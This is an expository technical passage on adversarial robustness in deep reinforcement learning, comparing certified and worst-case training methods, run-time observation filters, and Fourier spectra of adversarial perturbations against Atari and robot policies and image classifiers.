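Suppose a Pong network chooses between three actions, $c$ is 0.05, and the budget permits only two altered screens.

| Observation | Up | Stay | Down | Best rival minus "up" |
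|---|---|---|---|---|
| True screen | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 | -0.06 |
| Altered screen A | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.41 | -0.08 |
| Altered screen B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.33 | +0.02 |

On the true screen, "up" leads by more than the margin. But the penalty depends on the worst row, where another action has 0.57 and "up" has 0.55, so the penalty is +0.02. Training lowers the 0.57 and raises the 0.55 until "up" leads by at least 0.05 on every permitted screen. The penalty then stays at -0.05 and has no further effect.

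The penalty applies whether or not the other action is worse. If two joystick actions both move the paddle up, their true values are equal, but the penalty still pushes one value 0.05 above the other. The network cannot satisfy the penalty and estimate both values correctly.

A realistic perturbation budget allows too many observations to list, and nobody can find the worst one exactly for a deep network. Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations. The PGD variant searches $B(s)$ and penalises the most damaging observation it finds, which may not be the worst. The convex variant uses a convex relaxation, which encloses each non-linear unit of the network between simpler functions, to compute an upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)$ for all $\hat s$ in $B(s)$. It penalises this bound even if no observation in $B(s)$ reaches it.

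The PGD and convex variants both train without the penalty for the first 1.5 million of 6 million frames, then slowly raise the perturbation budget from zero. On one graphics card, standard training took about 15 hours, the PGD variant 40 and the convex variant 50.

### What a certificate covers

If the convex variant's upper bound is zero or less for every rival action, no observation in $B(s)$ can change the greedy action. This guarantee is called a certificate for the state $s$. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions with a certificate over 50 episodes, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. Scores are given both without attack and under the ten-step PGD attack.

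| Game | PGD variant: scores | Certified | Convex variant: scores | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → 21 | 0% | 21 → 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 → 23.7 | 0% | 30.0 → 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 → 1,006 | 0% | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 34,032 → 20,402 | 0% | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |

A missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. The PGD variant lost no reward in Pong, yet it had no certificates because its training did not keep the computed bounds tight.

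A certificate guarantees that the policy's action in one state will stay the same under any perturbation within a given budget. The action may still be a bad one. If every action in an episode is certified, an attacker within that budget cannot change the episode, so the total reward from that starting position is also guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues could guarantee the reward for the Pong episodes they ran, but not for Pong in general, because the game starts from random positions and nobody can check them all.

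If fewer than 100% of the states are certified, the guarantee for the episode is lost. If an attacker can choose between $m$ actions in each of $n$ uncertified states, there may be $m^n$ sequences to check, which is about a million for two actions and 20 states. A changed action also takes the agent to states it did not visit in the test, which the 98.4% in BankHeist does not cover. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) object to step-by-step certificates for the same reason, because an action that looks safe now may lead to a state where the next attack does great damage.

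### RADIAL and its interval bounds

RADIAL, the method Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, takes account of how much worse a changed action would be. It uses interval bound propagation, in which every pixel starts as an interval from its value minus $\epsilon$ to its value plus $\epsilon$. Each layer then computes lower and upper bounds on its outputs from the bounds on its inputs, and the final layer gives every action a range of Q-values, from $\underline Q$ to $\overline Q$.

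The linear policy from the worked example on minimal perturbations illustrates these ranges. Its Q-values were 0.61 for "up" and 0.55 for "down". With a budget of 0.05, the value for "up" ranges from 0.55 to 0.67 and the value for "down" from 0.50 to 0.60. The action is safe, because the worst change within that budget leaves "up" ahead by 0.01, but the ranges do not prove this because they overlap. The overlap arises because the lowest value for "up" and the highest value for "down" require different changes to the input, and no single observation produces both. Bounding the difference between the two Q-values directly, as the convex variant of SA-DDQN does, avoids the problem in this example.

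RADIAL penalises the overlap, weighted by the difference in value. For the action taken, $a$, and each alternative $y$,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}=\sum_y D_y\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12 D_y\big),\qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\ Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

In the example, $D_y$ is 0.06 and the loss is 0.06 × (0.05 + 0.03) = 0.0048. If "down" were as good as "up", $D_y$ would be zero and so would the loss. RADIAL therefore does not force apart the values of two joystick moves that have the same effect. For PPO, which outputs probabilities, RADIAL assumes that an attacker lowers the probabilities of good actions and raises those of bad actions as far as the bounds permit.

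Oikarinen and colleagues trained their agents with a budget of 1/255 and retested SA-DDQN's convex variant alongside them. The last column gives the "greedy worst-case reward", which they compute by taking, at each step, the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds leave possible.

| Game | Agent | Certified at 1/255 | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 5/255 | Greedy worst case at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
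| Pong | SA-DDQN | 100% | 21 | -19.8 | 21 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 89.4% | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | SA-DDQN | 100% | 30.0 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 99.8% | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| BankHeist | SA-DDQN | 97.6% | 1,237 | 1,130 | 1,197 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 98.1% | 1,350 | 1,183 | 1,345 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DDQN | 60.2% | 44,300 | 3,350 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 99.4% | 44,445 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

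The share of certified states does not reliably predict a policy's score. In Pong, every SA-DDQN action is certified against perturbations of 1/255, but the policy loses almost every rally at 5/255. RADIAL has fewer certified actions at 1/255 and loses no rallies at 5/255.

The SA-DDQN agent in RoadRunner keeps 44,300 points under PGD, but its greedy worst case is zero. Its true worst case lies somewhere between the two. The gap may exist because PGD missed the damaging perturbations, or because the bounds include actions that no perturbation can produce. An A3C agent without any defence kept all 21 points in Pong under PGD, even at 3/255, though its greedy worst case at 1/255 was -21. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its resistance to PGD to the pooling layers in its network and the randomness of its training. Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that A3C policies were vulnerable to even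 smaller changes, so it would be rash to call this agent robust.

SA-DDQN and RADIAL both train policies to resist small, independent changes to each pixel. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that policies trained with either method were less robust than standard policies to other changes that were chosen without reference to the policy.

### Estimating the worst-case reward during training

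A policy can resist perturbations at each step and still take needless risks. Liang and colleagues give the example of two routes home that are equally good without an attack, but one passes close to a bomb. Even a slight change of action there may be fatal, so an agent should prefer the other route.

One way to make a policy resist perturbations is to train it against an attacker that plans ahead. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating between training an SA-RL adversary against the current policy and training the policy against that adversary. The adversary is a second reinforcement learner and must be trained on its own experience.

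WocaR, the method of Liang and colleagues, estimates the harm without training an attacker. It trains an extra network, $\underline Q$, to satisfy

$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that an attacker could provoke in the next state. Suppose "left" is worth 8 there, "right" 2 and "stop" -10, and the bounds show that an attacker could provoke "left" or "right" but not "stop". The formula then uses 2. Ordinary Q-learning would use 8, and a method that feared every possible action would use -10. Since $\underline Q$ appears on both sides, the estimate takes in attacks on all later steps.

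The training loss then favours actions with both a high $\underline Q$ and a high ordinary value. WocaR also penalises changes of action, as SA-DDQN does, but gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. On the simulated Walker, its reward under the strongest attack was 20% higher than that of a policy trained in alternation with a PA-AD attacker, and it needed about half the training samples and half the running time. The policy trained against the PA-AD attacker hopped on one leg, which may work only against that attacker, while the WocaR policy lowered its body.

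The equation's exact solution is a rigorous worst-case value, but WocaR approximates it with a neural network, so $\underline Q$ is an estimate and does not guarantee any level of reward.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reweights episodes the agent has already played, so it doesn't need the extra network. An episode counts double if the worst-case policy implied by the bounds would have been twice as likely as the agent to take the recorded actions. These weights multiply from step to step and can explode or vanish, so the method works on short stretches of an episode and raises the budget gradually.

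Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, while earlier papers had typically used 30 to 200. The settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another. Policies throughout this literature may therefore look robust because nobody found the right settings for attacking them, and small differences in measured robustness between defended policies are not very reliable.

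### Does robustness have to cost performance?

The first theoretical result, proved by Zhang and colleagues in 2020, was that under attack there may be no policy that is best in every state. Their proof uses a three-state environment where the adversary may show any state in place of any other. With $\gamma=0.99$, the values under the strongest adversary are as follows.

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 or 3 |
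|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | about 34 | about 33 |
| Either action with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

"Always action 1" earns the most possible from states 2 and 3 and nothing from state 1. Any policy that earns something from state 1 must sometimes take action 2, which the adversary can exploit in the other two states. One therefore has to choose which starting state matters more, although an environment this small does have a best policy for any fixed starting state. Without an adversary, the ordinary best policy earns 100 from every state, so protection here means accepting less reward from at least one state, whichever policy one picks.

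Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reach the opposite conclusion by restricting the adversary. (An earlier version appeared in 2024.) They allow it to show only observations from

$$B^*(s)=\big\{\hat s\in B(s):\ a^*(\hat s)=a^*(s)\big\},$$

where $a^*(s)$ is now the ideal action in state $s$, the one with the highest true value $Q^*$. The adversary may therefore show only states within the budget that call for the same action as the true one. Under this condition they prove that an optimal robust policy exists and that it is the ordinary optimal policy.

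If every observation the attacker is permitted to show calls for the same action as the true state, the ideal policy acts correctly whatever it observes. The attack then doesn't reduce its performance, so no other policy can do better. The dispute is therefore about whether real attacks satisfy this condition.

The three-state environment does not meet this condition, because states 1 and 2 call for different actions. If the condition were imposed, the adversary could no longer swap them, and the counterexample would disappear. A robot with a faulty GPS reading may also fail the condition, since the best turn on one side of a wall would cause a crash on the other.

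Atari screens are a more favourable case. A change of one grey level does not move the ball, so the right action in the real game stays the same. But the altered picture is usually one that the game never produces, and $Q^*$ is defined only for real states, so someone has to decide which action is ideal for that picture. If they choose the ideal action for the original screen, the condition holds by definition.

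The condition is doubtful for simulated robots. An altered observation may describe another possible posture, and when motor forces are continuous, the ideal actions for two postures are almost never exactly equal. The proof also assumes a finite set of actions.

Li and colleagues reply that the exceptional states are very few in complex tasks, and that altering an observation with FGSM or PGD typically leaves the optimal action unchanged. Even so, a few states can decide the whole reward, such as the positions on a narrow bridge, and an attacker that plans ahead can steer the agent towards them.

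If a robust optimum does exist, why does standard training miss it? Their explanation is that it minimises an average error. A network can have a small average error and be badly wrong at a few inputs, which are the ones an attacker looks for. Li and colleagues show that robustness requires a small *largest* error,

$$\|Q_\theta-Q^*\|_\infty=\max_{s,a}\,|Q_\theta(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|,$$

and their own training methods minimise approximations to an error of this kind. This part of the work is useful even to a reader who rejects the condition.

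The penalties' effect on scores varied by task. On the simulated Humanoid, which has 376 inputs, Zhang and colleagues' version for PPO scored 6,624 without attack, against 5,271 for standard PPO, and the advantage held across at least 15 training runs of each. SA-DDQN lost four points in Freeway, and RADIAL lost 15% on HalfCheetah. On CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels, RADIAL reduced the score on the training levels from 8.31 to 7.12, but on the full range of levels the two agents scored 6.66 and 6.65. Some of what robust training gives up may be useful only on familiar levels.

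### Why training against the strongest attacker gets stuck

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li and colleagues, December 2025) finds a large trade-off between the two in practice. It compares standard policy optimisation with ARPO, which maximises the reward under the strongest adversary. Each "worst" figure below is the lowest average reward across six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

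| Robot | Standard: no attack | Standard: worst | ARPO: no attack | ARPO: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | -213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | -3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

On the Hopper, the most damaging attack was SA-RL for the standard policy and robust Sarsa for the ARPO policy. No attack reduces the ARPO Ant's reward much, but that policy earns less than a third of what the standard Ant earns without an attack. The ARPO Hopper earned 3,156 under one of the weaker attacks, about 50% more than with unaltered observations, so its policy cannot be close to the best available.

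Li and colleagues think that the best robust policy is better than this. In their theory, standard training and ARPO have the same best policy, but it is hard to reach. Policy gradient methods make small changes that raise the reward and stop at a stationary point, where no small change helps. Under smoothness assumptions, the paper proves that ARPO approaches such a point, but not that the policy there is good. In the proof, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ updates, apart from an error due to the imperfect adversary.

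In the three-state environment, an adversary can create a trap for the policy that takes either action with probability 0.5. Making the right action slightly more likely in state 2 improves this policy when there is no adversary. But an adversary responds by no longer showing state 2 when the agent is there and showing it when the agent is in state 1, where the same action is wrong. Changing the policy's response to any single observed state can never raise the worst-case value above 50. Moving step by step towards the policy that is best without an adversary lowers the worst-case value from 50 to 0, even though it raises the value without an adversary from 50 to 100.

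That environment doesn't satisfy Li and colleagues' condition, so they constructed one that does, with two states and two actions. There too, ARPO can stop at a robust policy whose improvement over the worst possible policy is less than half that of the policy standard training finds. They call such stopping points "sticky". The strongest adversary adds many of them, because a change that would eventually lead to a better policy often creates a new weakness first.

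Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength during training and mixes in standard policy optimisation. A weaker adversary reduces the reward of partly improved policies less, so training can pass through them to reach better ones. They report that BARPO consistently beats ARPO, both with and without attacks, and that the change does not alter which policy is optimal. However, ARPO's reward without attacks is easy to beat. On the Ant, it is 1,709, less than a third of the standard policy's reward.

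ARPO also seems to lose more points than the older penalties do. With the same budget on the Walker, PPO with Zhang and colleagues' penalty scored 4,912 points without attack and 2,468 under the strongest of five attacks in 2020. ARPO scored 2,095 without attack and 1,360 under the robust Sarsa attack, one of the same five. The comparison is rough because the code and training runs differ and the 2020 tests included no learned adversary. Still, it suggests that much of the lost score in the table comes from this way of training and not from robustness itself.

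### Assuming the worst when acting

Another family of methods moves the caution from training to the moment of action. *Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning*, a method by Sun and Zheng, keeps a list of the true states that could explain everything the agent has seen and done. For each action it takes the lowest Q-value over that list, and it chooses the action whose lowest value is highest:

$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M\cap B_\epsilon(\tilde s)}Q(m,a),$$

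where $\tilde s$ is the observation and $M$ is the list. Suppose the agent may be in cell A or cell B of a grid. "Left" is worth 10 in A and -5 in B, while "right" is worth 6 in A and 5 in B. The rule picks "right", which guarantees 5. If the agent was in A all along, it gives up 4 points for safety.

This method also puts the worst case into the learning target. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, asked whether the protection comes from using the worst case to choose actions or to set the learning target. Their variant, PB-GT, acts pessimistically on attacked observations while it gathers experience, but it learns ordinary Q-values from the true states and acts greedily after training. If that were enough, an agent trained this way could run with less computation once training ends.

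Under attack, PB-GT did only about as well as standard Q-learning. Venkatesh and colleagues then tested each learned Q-function with and without a worst-case rule for choosing actions, on a small grid, a continuous version of the grid, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Most of the protection came from that rule. The pessimistic learning target added a smaller gain on the small grid and no measurable gain on the continuous one.

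The result is relevant to the dispute about optimal policies because PB-GT learns towards $Q^*$, the values of the ordinary optimal policy. Even an accurate $Q^*$ does not protect an agent that trusts a false observation. On a grid, the best move often differs between neighbouring cells, so an attacker that reports the wrong cell violates Li and colleagues' condition.

The worst-case rule requires the attacker's budget, or at least an upper limit on it, and searches a set of states before every decision. On the small grid, it was also too cautious when no attacker was present, because the list of possible states seldom shrank to one. All three tasks are far smaller than Atari games.

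### Filtering the observation at run time

Filtering takes less work than retraining because it alters each observation before the policy receives it and leaves the policy unchanged. Mohan and colleagues included seven filters in the RoAd-RL benchmark and tested 192 configurations of attack and defence, using DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander and a simulated motorway.

| Filter | What it does |
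|---|---|
| Normalising and clipping | keeps every input between -1 and 1 |
| Temporal smoothing | averages the last three observations |
| Gaussian noise | adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 |
| Feature squeezing | rounds each input to 4 bits, or 16 levels |
| Median smoothing | takes the median of each input over the last five observations |
| Outlier clipping | limits values more than four median absolute deviations from the norm |
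| Detector | replaces a suspicious observation with the last clean one |

Some of these filters reduced the reward more than the attacks they were meant to stop, perhaps because the filters themselves distort observations. If inputs run from -1 to 1, 16 evenly spaced levels are about 0.13 apart, so rounding can shift a value by almost 0.07, more than the benchmark's largest perturbation budget of 0.05. A lander that reads its height and speed this coarsely may crash even without an attack. Taking the median of five observations can also make the agent react to where it was two steps ago.

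Temporal smoothing did consistently well. It weakens any perturbation that changes direction from step to step. If three successive observations are off by $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, their average is off by only $\epsilon/3$. Smoothing also delays the agent's information by about one step, but this is a small drawback in a task that changes slowly.

An attacker who knows about the filter can push in the same direction three times, which shifts the average by the full $\epsilon$. The attacks in RoAd-RL compute each perturbation from the policy and the current observation, without accounting for the filter, which acts afterwards. The results therefore measure protection against an attacker who does not know about the filter.

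Experience with image classifiers suggests that adapting an attack to the defence makes a great difference. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which stronger attacks broke 13 published defences. Temporal smoothing would be especially easy to adapt to, because averaging is linear and gradients pass through it. Rounding blocks the gradient, so an attacker would have to approximate it or use a method that doesn't need it, such as SA-RL, which can train an adversary against the filter and policy together. RoAd-RL's three built-in attacks, FGSM, PGD and a method that changes only the most influential inputs, all rely on the policy's gradients.

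## The spatial frequencies of minimal perturbations

Adversarial training makes a policy harder to mislead, but some perturbations still change its actions. In 2021, Korkmaz compared how coarse or fine the patterns are in perturbations that work on adversarially trained policies and in those that work on standard ones. A gradual darkening towards one side of the screen is a coarse pattern, while alternating lighter and darker pixels form the finest pattern a screen can show.

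### Pictures as sums of waves

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern of light and dark stripes repeats across a picture. On a frame 84 pixels wide, a frequency of 1 means the brightness rises and falls once between the left and right edges. The finest stripes alternate at every pixel and repeat 42 times. Since stripes can also run horizontally or at an angle, each pattern has two frequencies, $u$ cycles across the frame and $v$ cycles down it.

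Any picture of 84 by 84 pixels is a sum of such waves, each with its own strength and starting point. The two-dimensional Fourier transform finds them. For a perturbation $\eta$ on a square frame with $N$ pixels per side, it is

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1}\eta(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}.$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine wave and a sine wave with $u$ cycles across and $v$ cycles down. The formula multiplies the perturbation by the wave, pixel by pixel, and takes the average. If the perturbation is bright where the wave is bright and dark where it is dark, the products are mostly positive and the average is large. If the two are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel. The sine and cosine together detect stripes wherever they begin, and the magnitude $|F(u,v)|$ measures how strongly the perturbation contains that wave.

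On an 84 by 84 frame, $u$ and $v$ run from -41 to 42, and their signs indicate which way the stripes lean. Published pictures of a Fourier transform usually put $F(0,0)$ in the centre and higher frequencies further out.

### The energy at each frequency

To turn this two-dimensional picture into a curve, Korkmaz adds up the squared magnitudes of all waves whose larger frequency is $f$:

$$E(f)=\sum_{\max(|u|,|v|)=f}|F(u,v)|^2 .$$

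The 2021 paper describes this sum in words, and *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* gives the formula but omits the absolute value signs that negative frequencies require. With the scaling used here, the energies at all frequencies add up to the mean squared change per pixel. $E(f)$ therefore shows how a perturbation's squared $\ell_2$ length is distributed across frequencies.

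A frame of 4 by 4 pixels is small enough to check by hand. Its frequencies run from -1 to 2 along each axis, so there are 16 waves. Each perturbation in the table has a mean squared change of 1.

| Perturbation | $E(0)$ | $E(1)$ | $E(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard of +1 and -1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One pixel brighter by 4 | 1/16 | 8/16 | 7/16 |

The uniform change is the same at every pixel, so all its energy is at frequency zero. The checkerboard alternates at every pixel in both directions, so all its energy is in the wave with $u=v=2$. For the single changed pixel, the product with each of the 16 waves has magnitude 4/16 and squared magnitude 1/16. Its energy is therefore spread evenly over the waves, but $E(1)$ is eight times as large as $E(0)$ because the larger of the two frequencies is 1 for eight waves and 0 for only one.

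On an 84 by 84 frame, this effect dominates the curve. There is one wave at $f=0$, $8f$ waves at each frequency from 1 to 41, and 167 at $f=42$. For a single changed pixel, $E(f)$ rises linearly up to $f=41$, and frequencies above 21 hold 74% of the energy. Random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel gives the same curve on average. A rising $E(f)$ therefore does not show that a perturbation consists mainly of fine detail. To interpret the curve, one has to compare it with the curve for an even spectrum or for another policy.

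*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) uses a different method, for image classifiers, that avoids the problem. It averages the squared magnitudes over each ring of points equally far from the centre, so the number of waves in a ring no longer matters, and then divides by the total power. A single changed pixel then gives a flat line. The division also makes large and small perturbations comparable, whereas $E(f)$ rises at every frequency when the perturbation is scaled up.

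Neither curve shows where on the screen a perturbation lies. If the changed pixel moves from the ball to an empty corner, every magnitude stays the same. Equally fine vertical and horizontal stripes also contribute to the same point on a curve.

### Perturbations for standard and adversarially trained agents

Korkmaz trained the standard agents with double DQN (DDQN) and the adversarially trained agents with SA-DDQN. For the frequency experiment, Korkmaz ran the Carlini–Wagner search in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway to find minimal perturbations below 1/255 per pixel, the budget of SA-DDQN's certificates.

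Korkmaz then took the Fourier transform of each perturbation, displayed one example for each agent and game, and averaged $E(f)$ over all the perturbations.

In all three games, the perturbations for the SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies and less at high frequencies than those for the standard agents. The difference is also visible in the individual examples, where the bright parts of the transform lie closer to the centre. The paper plots the averages as curves, but it gives no single figure for the size of the shift and does not state how many perturbations each average includes. Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies "may be more sensitive towards low frequency perturbations".

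Adversarial training may have this effect because broad patterns are usually much stronger in images than fine ones. Suppose a network can recognise a situation either from a broad pattern whose strength varies by 0.5 between frames or from a fine pattern whose strength varies by 0.01. To move a Q-value by 0.1, it has to multiply the broad pattern's strength by 0.2 or the fine pattern's by 10. A perturbation that adds 0.01 to the pattern's strength then moves the Q-value by 0.002 if the network uses the broad pattern and by 0.1 if it uses the fine one. A training penalty on changed actions should therefore favour the broad pattern. The experiment did not test this explanation, which may apply less well to Atari screens because their small, sharp-edged objects give them more fine detail than most photographs.

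### What the shift implies about sensitivity

Close to the original observation, the shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the action lies along the gradient of the greedy action's margin over the alternative. Its spectrum therefore shows roughly which frequencies can change that policy's action with the least perturbation, but not whether one policy is more sensitive than another at those frequencies. The following perturbation lengths are invented to illustrate the difference.

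| Policy | Shortest low-frequency change that alters the action | Shortest high-frequency change that alters the action |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The search would find a high-frequency perturbation for the standard policy and a low-frequency one for the adversarially trained policy, even though the adversarially trained policy is harder to mislead at both frequencies. Korkmaz's result is compatible with this table, but also with one in which the 0.8 is replaced by 0.3 and adversarial training has made the policy easier to mislead at low frequencies. Telling these cases apart would require adding low-frequency perturbations of the same length to both policies' observations and comparing the results.

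The 1/255 limit also complicates the comparison, because a state contributes to the average only if the search finds a perturbation below the limit. The search probably succeeds in nearly every state for a standard agent, but it may succeed in only a few for an SA-DDQN agent, perhaps those where two actions have almost equal Q-values. The two averages may describe different kinds of situation as well as different policies.

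The choice of attack also affects the spectrum. The elastic-net method concentrates its changes on fewer pixels, which spreads their energy across a wide range of frequencies, as in the single-pixel example. PGD takes the sign of the gradient at each step, which turns a smooth wave into hard-edged stripes. These stripes keep about 81% of their energy at the original frequency, and the rest goes to higher ones. Three attacks on the same policy could therefore produce three different curves.

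In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) found that PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained image classifier lay mainly at low frequencies. When they removed the highest frequencies from attacked images, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack hardly changed (43.1% before and 43.8% after), but accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 39.8% to 61.1%. The Carlini–Wagner perturbations may have relied more on fine detail, or they may have pushed the images only just past the point where the label changes, so that any slight alteration undid them. Either way, results from one of these attacks need not hold for the other.

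SA-DDQN was also the only defence in Korkmaz's frequency experiment. RADIAL penalises different states and actions, and methods that plan for the worst case over an episode train the network in yet another way, so their minimal perturbations may not have the same spectrum.

### Did the attack overcome the certificates?

Korkmaz also writes that the Carlini–Wagner search overcame SA-DDQN's certified defence within the certified bound. No perturbation within that bound can succeed in a state that has a certificate. If a search finds one that does, either the state had no certificate or there is an error in the attack or in the program that computes the certificates.

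Korkmaz's paper does not specify which variant of SA-DDQN it used. If it used the PGD variant, no certificates limited the attack, because Zhang and colleagues found none for that variant in any game. If it used the convex variant, their figures suggest that an attacker could look for perturbations in about half of all states in RoadRunner and about one in sixty in BankHeist.

Freeway is harder to explain. The paper reports successful perturbations there too, even though all of the convex variant's actions in that game were certified. The share of certified actions can differ between agents trained in the same way, but Oikarinen and colleagues' retest found such a difference only for RoadRunner, not for Freeway. If Korkmaz used the convex variant, the Freeway average may therefore come from a small number of unusual states.

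The paper does not report computing the certificate for each state in which the attack succeeded, which would be a direct check, so its result does not contradict the certificates. It does show that training with SA-DDQN does not protect every state, which is a fair criticism of calling the whole policy certified. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later summarised the finding more cautiously, as showing that one can compute adversarial perturbations for robust policies. The frequency experiment measured changed actions rather than lost reward, so it does not show how much harm these perturbations would do in play.

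### The same shift in image classifiers

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar shift in image classifiers. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, they used PGD to attack a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one, both trained on the 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They then averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the successful perturbations. These were spread evenly over the frequencies for the standard classifier, but were weighted towards low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as ordinary photographs are.

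Yin and colleagues also ran the direct test that the 2021 experiment lacked. They added one wave at a time to 1,000 test images, always with an $\ell_2$ length of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The standard classifier made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained classifier did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest. With random noise confined to a narrow band around frequency zero, the standard classifier had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training therefore made a classifier more sensitive to some low-frequency changes, though these were far larger than the perturbations in the Atari experiment. A length of 4 spread over a whole CIFAR-10 colour image is a typical change of at least 18 grey levels per value.

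The same pattern appeared with more familiar kinds of image damage. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier labelled correctly, averaged over five severity levels for each kind of damage.

| Images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 81.8 |
| Changed contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 |

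Blur and noise mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on blur and noise but lowered it on fog and contrast. Part of that drop reflects the adversarially trained classifier's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Averaged over severities, fog reduced the standard classifier's accuracy by about 6 points relative to unaltered images and the adversarially trained one's by about 15. Contrast changes reduced them by 14 and 10 points respectively. The evidence for a specific weakness at low frequencies therefore comes more from fog than from contrast.

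Robustness depends on more than frequency, as another experiment by Yin and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier on images with random noise whose average strength matched that of fog at every frequency. The classifier became more resistant to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog and the noise have the same average Fourier magnitudes but differ in how their waves are arranged, which the magnitudes do not capture.

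Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, object to generalising from CIFAR-10. They compared it with ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version. For each dataset they trained a standard and an adversarially trained classifier, attacked both with PGD, and measured which frequencies in the perturbation had the most influence on the output. (They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves.)

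On CIFAR-10, Maiya and colleagues found the familiar shift from high to low frequencies. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the influential frequencies were already in the low to middle range after standard training, and adversarial training concentrated them further. They conclude that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, so the perturbations are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. They found similar patterns with a second network design, with $\ell_2$ attacks and with shrunken ImageNet pictures, so neither the network nor the image size seems to be the cause.

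They also restricted the attack to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard classifier and low-frequency attacks against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training made the classifiers more robust across the whole frequency range but didn't change which frequencies were most effective for the attack. The results on those two datasets resemble the invented table above, in which the adversarially trained policy is harder to mislead at both low and high frequencies.

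The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, adversarial training moves perturbations towards lower frequencies or concentrates them there. They differ over how far this holds beyond CIFAR-10 and what it implies. Given Maiya and colleagues' results, a low-frequency spectrum alone is not good evidence of a new low-frequency weakness. Even on CIFAR-10, it does not show that high frequencies are harmless. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that robust classifiers push perturbations towards low frequencies, but that perturbations can still greatly reduce accuracy after either their low or their high frequencies are filtered out.

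Korkmaz's results on three games match the CIFAR-10 pattern in one respect, since the perturbations for the standard agents had more of their energy at high frequencies. But if the spectrum depends on the images, it may differ from game to game. A game with broad areas of changing colour might give a different spectrum from one in which a few small objects move over a flat background.

### Later spectra of policies

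Korkmaz returned to the subject twice. The 2023 paper on redefining robustness calculated $E(f)$ for whole observations in Riverraid, before and after various changes. Carlini–Wagner perturbations raised the energy at higher frequencies, while natural alterations to the image, such as changes in brightness, affected other frequency bands.

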